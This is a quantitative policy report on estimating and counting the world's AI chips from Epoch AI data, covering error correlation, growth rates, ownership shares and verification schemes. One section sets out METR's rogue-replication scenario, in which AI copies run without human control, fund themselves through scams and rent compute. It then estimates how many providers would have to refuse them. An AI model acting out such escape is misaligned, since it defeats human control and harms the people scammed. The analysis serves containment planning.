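Epoch AI's data on chip sales, owners and sites are partly built from each other. Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing up its sales total, except for SpaceXAI, whose chips it takes from its site data. It then uses the ownership estimates to guess which chips most sites hold, and the sales total to estimate how much of the world its list of sites covers.

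This can make a check circular. Suppose someone tried to confirm the world total by dividing the capacity at the listed sites, $L$, by the list's coverage. Coverage is $L/T$, where $T$ is the world total from the sales data (after an allowance for installation time), so the result is

$$\frac{L}{L/T} = T$$

The answer is always the total that went in, whether or not it was right.

Shared assumptions can hide errors in a less obvious way. Suppose Epoch AI dated customers' switch from Hoppers to Blackwells a few months too early. At about $26,000 for a Hopper and $37,000 for a B200, $1 billion buys 38,000 H100e of Hoppers or 68,000 H100e of Blackwells, so the sales estimate for the affected chips would be about three-quarters too high. A 100 MW site can run about 68,000 H100e of Hoppers or 120,000 H100e of Blackwells, so the estimates for the affected sites would also be about three-quarters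 too high. The sales and site totals would still agree, although both would be too high.

Agreement between estimates is worth less when they share errors. If $n$ estimates are equally accurate and each pair has a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, their average is only as good as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.8, five estimates are worth about 1.2 independent ones. They would also tend to agree closely even when all of them were badly wrong.

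Nobody has measured these correlations, but the estimates rely on the same few analysts throughout. SemiAnalysis supplied Epoch AI with prices for Blackwell racks, the size of hyperscalers' discounts, a typical PUE for rented data centres and much of the evidence on Huawei's output. Epoch AI compared Bloomberg's and Omdia's estimates of the hyperscalers' 2024 purchases, but it first scaled Omdia's to total 45% of Nvidia's revenue, partly to match Bloomberg's. Agreement between the two is therefore evidence only of how the purchases were divided between companies. Epoch AI also chose its 2025 shares to fit Nvidia's remarks about its customers, so the fit isn't evidence for the shares.

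### Which checks are independent?

The best check on an estimate is a true count published afterwards. Amazon's count of its Trainium2 chips is the clearest case. As of 28 January 2026, Epoch AI still stated in its data file that it was "relatively confident" Amazon had shipped more than 2 million. About a week later, Amazon announced a count of 1.4 million. Epoch AI had said it was least confident in its Trainium figures, but it didn't know how wrong they could be. It had also called the large Trainium data centres a "robust floor" on the total, and that lower limit of about a million chips proved correct.

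A company's disclosure can't independently test an estimate that already relies on it. Epoch AI now bases its Trainium2 estimate mainly on Amazon's number, so future agreement between the two won't show that the estimate is accurate. Even an independent figure can mislead, because companies choose their own definitions. Nvidia, for example, counted each Blackwell as two GPUs.

Permit figures come from a developer's engineering plans, so they are independent of analysts' chip estimates. They can be used to check estimates of a site's power or cooling, but not how many chips it holds. The check is useful only if the permit and the estimate cover the same buildings, which they apparently didn't in Epoch AI's comparison for Omaha.

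Counts of visible equipment are similarly independent of sales data. SemiAnalysis's chiller count at Colossus 2 is especially good evidence because it came before SpaceX disclosed the number of chips, so SemiAnalysis could not have adjusted its assumptions to match the disclosed figure.

Several figures for one site may share an assumption. At Abilene, for example, Epoch AI's calculations from cooling equipment and from chips both multiply a building's IT power by an assumed PUE. If the assumed PUE is too high, both results will be too high, so Epoch AI's six figures for each building provide less evidence than six independent measurements would.

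Customs records and the 2025 list of GPU clusters show similar American shares. Both sources are imperfect, but they can support each other because their faults are different.

### How quickly do the figures go out of date?

Even a perfect estimate soon becomes too low. Epoch AI estimated from data through 2025 that the world's computing capacity doubles every seven months, with a 90% interval from six to eight months. Multiplying a figure that is $t$ months old by $2^{t/d}$, where $d$ is the doubling time in months, brings it up to date. With a doubling time of seven months, a figure six months old is too low by a factor of about 1.8.

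The estimate of a seven-month doubling time comes from a trend fitted to the capacity sold each quarter since 2022, not to the stock. That period includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time for new capacity since 2024 at nine months.

| Age of figure | Multiply by, if capacity doubles every 7 months | Multiply by, if it doubles every 9 months |
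|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 24 months | 10.8 | 6.3 |

The stock can grow faster than sales for a while after sales growth slows, because it is still small compared with what companies are adding. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, while companies added 2.7 times as much capacity as in 2024. By November 2026, capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, equivalent to doubling every 8.7 months. The nine-month column is therefore better for updating a recent figure.

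Applying both rates to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 gives 47–59 million sold by early December 2026. The range would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the starting figure. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

These corrections apply to computing capacity. The number of chips grows more slowly because each new generation is more powerful. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* puts cumulative shipments at roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, which happens to match the total in H100e. Nvidia made about half of them. If it ships another 5.9 million in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, its cumulative count will rise by only about 60%.

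Using figures from different dates also distorts ratios. Dividing the capacity at listed sites in June by the world total for the previous December would overstate coverage by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8, before allowing for installation time.

### Chips that are sold but not running

Installation delays partly offset the effect of age. If every chip takes three months to install, only the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would be running at the end of March 2026. By early December, 37–44 million would be running, out of 47–59 million sold.

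The delay varies from place to place. Epoch AI notes that chips sit in warehouses when the electrical grid can't supply enough power. It also warns that it may overestimate how many chips hyperscalers received in a particular quarter, because server makers may still have some of them.

The sales total also leaves out Nvidia's inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of recent quarterly sales. Companies generally value inventory at cost, and Nvidia charges several times what its chips cost, so the inventory could be more than a month's supply. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. If finished B200s had made up a quarter of the inventory's value (an illustrative share), Nvidia would have held about 820,000 of them, or 2 million H100e, a tenth of all the capacity sold by then. The true amount could be much smaller, because inventory also includes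 raw materials, unfinished products and networking equipment.

Uncertainty about chip lifetimes matters much less while sales are growing this fast. If every chip had stopped working after exactly three years, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the stock at the end of 2025 would have excluded everything sold in 2022. Epoch AI's data for that year, which cover only Nvidia and Google, include about 870,000 chips, but these amount to only 280,000 H100e, or 1.4% of the total.

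If chip sales stopped growing and held steady, lifetimes would matter far more. The stock would eventually be twice as large if chips lasted six years instead of three.

A chip can also remain useful after the leading developers have moved on to newer ones. Epoch AI found that the median time from a leading chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. A smaller company could keep renting out the chip after that.

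### Do five companies still own more than half?

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia's computing capacity and that owners it doesn't name hold roughly a quarter. Suppose the unnamed owners actually have 50% more than estimated, and that these extra chips were missing from the total. For every 100 chips in the original estimate there would be 112.5, so the hyperscalers' share would be

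$$\frac{60}{112.5} = 53\%$$

The five hyperscalers would still own more than half of the chips. The unnamed owners would need to have 80% more chips than estimated to bring that share down to half.

If the total was right but Epoch AI had credited some of the unnamed owners' chips to the hyperscalers, the hyperscalers' share would instead fall by the full 12.5 percentage points, to 47.5%. So the claim is fairly safe for Nvidia's chips if the error is in the total, but not if it is in the hyperscalers' share.

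The claim survives both errors when all accelerators are counted. Epoch AI puts the hyperscalers' share of the world's capacity at 71%, because Google and Amazon also own many of the chips they design. Unnamed owners have about 3.5 million of the 20 million H100e. If they actually had 50% more, the hyperscalers' share would be 65% if the extra capacity was missing from the total, and 62% if Epoch AI had wrongly credited it to the hyperscalers.

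The 71% is for the end of 2025, so it also has to survive a year of growth. If the world's capacity has since grown by a factor of $G$ and the five companies received a share $s$ of what was added, their share now is

$$\frac{0.71 + (G-1)s}{G}$$

The five companies very probably still own more than half of the world's capacity. With 2.6-fold growth in capacity, their share would fall below half only if they received less than 37% of what was added. Nvidia's hyperscale customers accounted for 56% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026. That group may include SpaceX as well as the five, but Google and Amazon were also adding their own chips.

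### How many providers would have to refuse?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, describes a scenario it calls rogue replication. Someone steals or publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, and copies of the model start operating without human control. They earn money, perhaps through online scams, and use it to rent or buy hardware to run more copies. One possible response is for companies that rent out accelerators to refuse to serve the copies. How many companies would have to take part?

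Suppose the named owners have 75% of the capacity and the goal is to close off 95%. Even if all the named owners refused, hosts with another 20% would have to join them. That is four-fifths of the remaining 25%. If $N$ hosts share that 25% equally, the number that must refuse is

$$N \times \frac{0.95 - 0.75}{0.25} = 0.8N$$

With 50 hosts, this is 40. With 1,000 hosts, it is 800.

Hosts actually vary in size, and a few large ones would make the task easier. The last column of the table assumes that a host's size is inversely proportional to its rank.

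| Hosts sharing the last 25% | Must refuse, if all are the same size | Must refuse, if size falls with rank |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 224 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 811 |

The result still depends mainly on the number of hosts, which is not established by any public source. The capacity of the unnamed owners matters much less. If they had 50% more than estimated, and the estimated total had also missed those extra chips, the number of equal-sized hosts that must refuse would rise only from 800 to 850 out of 1,000. A reliable list of hosts would therefore help answer this question far more than better sales figures would.

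China had about 9% of the world's capacity on its territory at the end of 2025. If providers there didn't take part, companies elsewhere could close off at most about 91%, even if they all refused.

Closing off 95% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would still leave 1 million, equivalent to 125,000 servers with eight H100s each. One such server has 640 GB of memory, enough to hold a model with 500 billion parameters at 8 bits each. If other customers were already using 95% of the remaining servers, more than 6,000 would still be free. The refusals could limit how many copies of a rogue model ran, but couldn't by themselves stop it from running.

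### Chips that nobody can rent

A company's share of the world's AI chips doesn't measure how much capacity a new customer can rent from it. Epoch AI notes that Meta has no cloud division and rents some capacity from Google and CoreWeave. Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, products such as Search, and cloud customers. Many cloud chips are also unavailable to new customers. For example, Epoch AI says that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts.

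The hyperscalers other than Meta owned about 12.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of that capacity a new customer could rent. The next table uses two sets of illustrative assumptions and leaves out CoreWeave and Chinese owners.

| Share available to new customers | Hyperscalers' rentable chips (H100e) | Unnamed owners' rentable chips (H100e) | Hyperscalers' share of the rental market |
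|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of hyperscalers' chips, half of unnamed owners' | 4.0 million | 1.8 million | 70% |
| One-fifth of hyperscalers' chips, four-fifths of unnamed owners' | 2.4 million | 2.8 million | 46% |

Even if five companies own most of the world's accelerators, smaller companies could control most of those available to rent. Both totals are below the 9 million H100e that King estimated were available to rent outside the American AI laboratories.

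The rentable share can change without any chips changing owners. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 is now in one sense part of the rental market, because Anthropic is renting it, but other customers can't rent it while Anthropic is using it.

Resale changes which companies have to refuse customers. Where Microsoft resells capacity from neoclouds, Microsoft would have to turn customers away. If 100 small companies each rent servers from Amazon and resell access, Amazon might not know who the final users are, so its refusal would work only if it could make the resellers check their customers. Brokers that own no chips would also have to take part.

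SemiAnalysis's directory offers another way to estimate how many companies would have to refuse a rogue customer. If its 209 providers cover 95% of the rental market, refusals from all of them would close off that share, provided that nobody resold the chips to the customer. But if the unlisted providers have three times as many GPUs as SemiAnalysis believes, the same refusals would cover only about 86%.

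## Could the chips be counted instead of estimated?

Accelerators have serial numbers, and the most advanced ones also contain a unique cryptographic key, so it should be possible to count them. No government has published such a count. Chipmakers, server makers, cloud companies and customs agencies each hold some of the necessary records, but nobody requires them to combine the data. Most current proposals are meant to catch smugglers or forecast electricity demand, and would produce a count of chips only as a by-product.

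The table gives a rough upper limit on what each measure could cover if everyone complied.

| Measure | Share of the world's capacity | Earliest start | Would it reach small hosts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of US-controlled exports | About a sixth | No date set | Only if resellers report |
| Chip Security Act | Part of the same sixth | 2027 | Some of those abroad |
| Nvidia's monitoring software | About 70% | Available now, mostly optional | If they install it |
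| Inspection of the sites on Epoch AI's list | About 46% | No date set | No |
| US energy survey, if it also asked about chips | About three-quarters | 2027 | Above 1 MW |
| Unit sales by country from US chip designers | Over 85% | Next quarterly reports | In totals, not by name |

### A register of serial numbers

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a central register of chips and their owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, would run it. BIS can already read the electronic filings that exporters submit before each shipment, but these filings show everything a customer has ever received, not what it has now. Most customers don't have to keep inventory logs for BIS, although data centres approved under one special programme must keep them and report twice a year.

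A register of exports would miss most of the world's chips, because about three-quarters of capacity is in the United States. About 9% is in China and roughly a sixth is in other countries. The register would still be useful, because estimates for those countries are among the least reliable. Counting the American chips would require a separate rule for domestic sales.

Whether the register included small hosts would depend on how far it tracked each chip. Distributors such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro usually sell through resellers, many of them small firms. A register that recorded only the first sale would often list a server maker or a distributor. Recording every resale could add a university with a single server, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that re-exporters and governments everywhere would cooperate.

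They also suggest a way to check whether registered chips are where they should be. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24–48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If it asked for 400 chips and 20 never arrived, it would estimate that about 5% of the registered chips were missing, with a 90% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. A sample of 400 would give about the same precision whether the register held 10,000 chips or 10 million. Some chips might fail to arrive for innocent reasons, and the test would not cover chips that were never registered.

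The extra work for data centres would be small, since they already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s each year.

### How timing shows where a chip is

A chip could also help confirm its own location. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge, the chip answers using its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests using such checks to support an audited register, because the checks are harder to fake than GPS readings or internet addresses.

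If the round trip takes time $t$ and the signal travels at speed $v$, the distance $d$ to the chip satisfies

$$d \le \frac{v t}{2}$$

Light in a vacuum covers about 3,000 km in 10 milliseconds. A chip that responds to a signal within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most 1,500 km away, since the signal has to go there and back. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. Delays in the chip or the network make the chip seem farther away than it is, so the method gives only a maximum distance.

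Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip can be at most about 1,000 km away, so it can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away, or on the mainland, which is farther. But it could easily be across the strait in Johor, because 20 km of fibre adds only 0.2 milliseconds to the round trip. Timing is therefore much better for ruling out China than for telling Singapore from Malaysia.

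Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that chips near the border of a country under export controls may need additional checks. Hanoi, for example, is about 140 km from China. A landmark there could rule out China only if the chip replied within about 0.9 milliseconds, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the method's precision relatively low, while the former engineer Tim Fist expects it to identify the country, according to TechSpot.

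Avellar and Grunewald warn that owners could try to hide where a chip is by adding delay, or make it seem closer to a landmark by using unusually fast private fibre. The second trick works only if the system converts time to distance using typical internet speeds. Using the speed of light instead prevents it, but gives a larger possible area. An attacker who controlled a landmark server or had copied a chip's key could still fake the result.

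Chips respond only once they are installed and connected to a network, so the method would miss chips in transit or in warehouses. But it would directly measure how many chips are running, which sales figures can't show.

Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. The highest figure is about $2 for each data-centre chip that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. Avellar and Grunewald think the method could be in use within about a year, and a rudimentary prototype already works on H100s. Google may be further ahead, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that, according to two sources, Google's parent company tracks its TPUs in a similar way across all of its data centres.

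### Nvidia's own monitoring software

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that could count many of its chips. The company presented it as a tool for monitoring the health of GPU fleets, including their temperature and power use. It also shows which country each chip is in, according to an Nvidia statement to Wccftech. It became generally available in May 2026 (Pinkston, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Fleet Intelligence for GPU Monitoring*).

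Customers choose whether to install the tracking software, so the number of chips it detects is only a lower limit. Smugglers have an obvious reason to refuse, so TechSpot doubted that the software would do much against them. Nvidia now plans to make tracking compulsory for certain foreign customers, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026).

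If every owner of Nvidia chips took part, the software could cover about 70% of the world's capacity. But the location feature was reportedly due to appear first on Blackwells, which made up about 65% of the Hopper and Blackwell capacity that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025.

Nvidia hasn't promised to publish any totals. Even a count of the chips reporting from each country would give researchers a lower limit that didn't depend on prices, customs codes or satellite images.

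### Sending inspectors

Inspectors could visit data centres and compare serial numbers with the owner's records. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list in late November held almost half of the world's capacity by Epoch's central estimate, so relatively few visits could cover many chips. Small hosts would take far more work, because inspectors would have to visit a thousand hosts with 1,000 H100s each to count 1 million H100e.

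Inspectors can also be shown fake servers. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with non-working replicas carrying copied serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works. If a tenth of the servers at a site were fakes, testing 30 at random would give inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one.

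Video inspections would be cheaper, but the owner could replace the live feed with AI-generated video. An auditor can make this harder by telling staff to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

None of this helps with sites that inspectors don't know about. International nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq, where they concentrated on particular facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. Inspectors who find too few chips may also be unable to tell where the others went, as Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed showed.

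### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have been diverted. It isn't law as of 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, a week after the Super Micro indictment (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, Senator Banks's office posted a report that the bill would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, and the final text was expected in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

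The bill would accept inspections, company attestations and timing signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), so it wouldn't necessarily put a location check in every chip. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be unannounced, so owners might have time to move chips.

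The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows an earlier deadline of 180 days crossed out. If the bill becomes law this month, the requirement could start as late as December 2027. It would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, but not to those that stay in the United States. The text that Rehman quotes doesn't call for a public total.

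The chip industry has disagreed about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America reported that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators on 3 December that he believes computers containing Nvidia's chips are being smuggled.

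### Compulsory energy reports

A European Commission regulation already requires data centres in the European Union to report their energy use if they have at least 500 kW of IT power. That much power is enough for only about 340 H100s or 240 B200s, so the rule covers much smaller sites than any public list of AI data centres does. Operators must also report on their IT equipment, according to EUDCA, an industry association.

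In practice, only about 770 facilities, or 36% of those eligible, reported in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. One reason is that 21 countries hadn't passed the necessary national laws by the end of January 2025, and operators in three countries had no way to report at all, according to Dietrich's *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (2025). Many operators also lacked accurate data, as Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reported. Concerns about confidentiality then compromised the second round, according to Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026).

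The United States is planning something similar. On 27 November 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, of data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects 1,400 respondents and plans to start in 2027. The agency told senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey, according to Senator Warren's office (2026), but the November notice doesn't specify whether companies will have to respond. The EIA first ran three voluntary pilots, in which it asked 196 companies about at least one data centre each (EIA, 2026). Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

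A host with 1,000 H100s needs about 1.5 MW, so it would exceed both the European and American thresholds if it had its own building. If it rented space, the building's operator might report the electricity without naming the host. Other American measures cover only much larger sites. Federal regulators have approved a register of electricity users of 50 MW or more, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). The same article reports that Congress passed a bill on 1 December that would add computing sites to an existing EIA form.

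Energy use is only indirect evidence of the number of chips, but the EIA could add a question to its proposed survey about how many accelerators of each model a site contains. If every eligible site answered, the survey would count most of the chips in the United States, and so most of the world's. The EIA estimates that without this question, the survey will take respondents about 12,200 hours in total, or under nine hours each. The question would add to this, and operators that rent out space would have to ask their tenants. The public can comment on the proposal until 26 January 2027.

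The results would still be somewhat out of date, because the 2027 survey would cover 2026 and capacity has been more than doubling each year.

### What are the objections?

New rules may miss chips that companies have already sold, but this matters less each year while the stock is growing quickly. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up about 38% of it in one year and 15% in two. Software updates could add location checks to some older chips. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware is probably too weak, so an owner might be able to undo the update.

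Security is a more serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that location checks would give attackers new ways into the systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out requiring a "kill switch" that could disable a chip remotely. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because badly written software can let attackers in even without a kill switch. The risk would be smaller if the software could only answer timing signals and couldn't change how the chip works.

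Companies also want to keep their chip counts from competitors. The EIA plans to publish only combined figures, which would protect most American companies. In a country with one large data centre, though, the national total would almost reveal that site's count. A statistics agency could publish a single figure for several small countries, but researchers would lose the detail they most need.

Some owners will refuse. The EU's 36% response rate shows that a legal duty isn't enough without enforcement. China is unlikely to let American officials inspect or track chips on its territory, and Huawei's chips wouldn't be part of an American scheme anyway. A register would at least make refusals visible, because it would show which registered chips had never responded.

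### Publishing unit sales

A much cheaper option is for chipmakers to publish how many of each chip they sold and the country where the customer installed them. Chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD make up about 95% of the capacity in Epoch AI's sales data. Even if those data omit 10% of the world's capacity, these four companies' chips would still account for over 85% of it.

If companies reported unit sales, estimators would not have to guess prices, a likely cause of Epoch AI's undercount of Blackwells. A single number that Amazon disclosed about Trainium2 corrected a much larger error. Reporting by the country where chips are installed would also avoid the distortion in Nvidia's old billing figures, which greatly overstated Singapore's share.

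Companies could start publishing chip counts in their next quarterly reports. Google and Amazon know where they install their own chips. Nvidia would need information from server makers and resellers, but it already identifies many of its final customers. There is a precedent, since Cambricon publishes its annual unit sales. One drawback is that rivals could use such figures to work out a company's average prices.

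The figures would include small hosts' chips in the right national totals but wouldn't show how many hosts there are. Chipmakers and server makers could also publish the number of final customers by chips bought, such as fewer than 100 or between 100 and 1,000, though companies that buy through several resellers might be counted more than once. Chips that move to another country after installation would stay in the wrong country's total unless someone reported the move, which smugglers wouldn't do.
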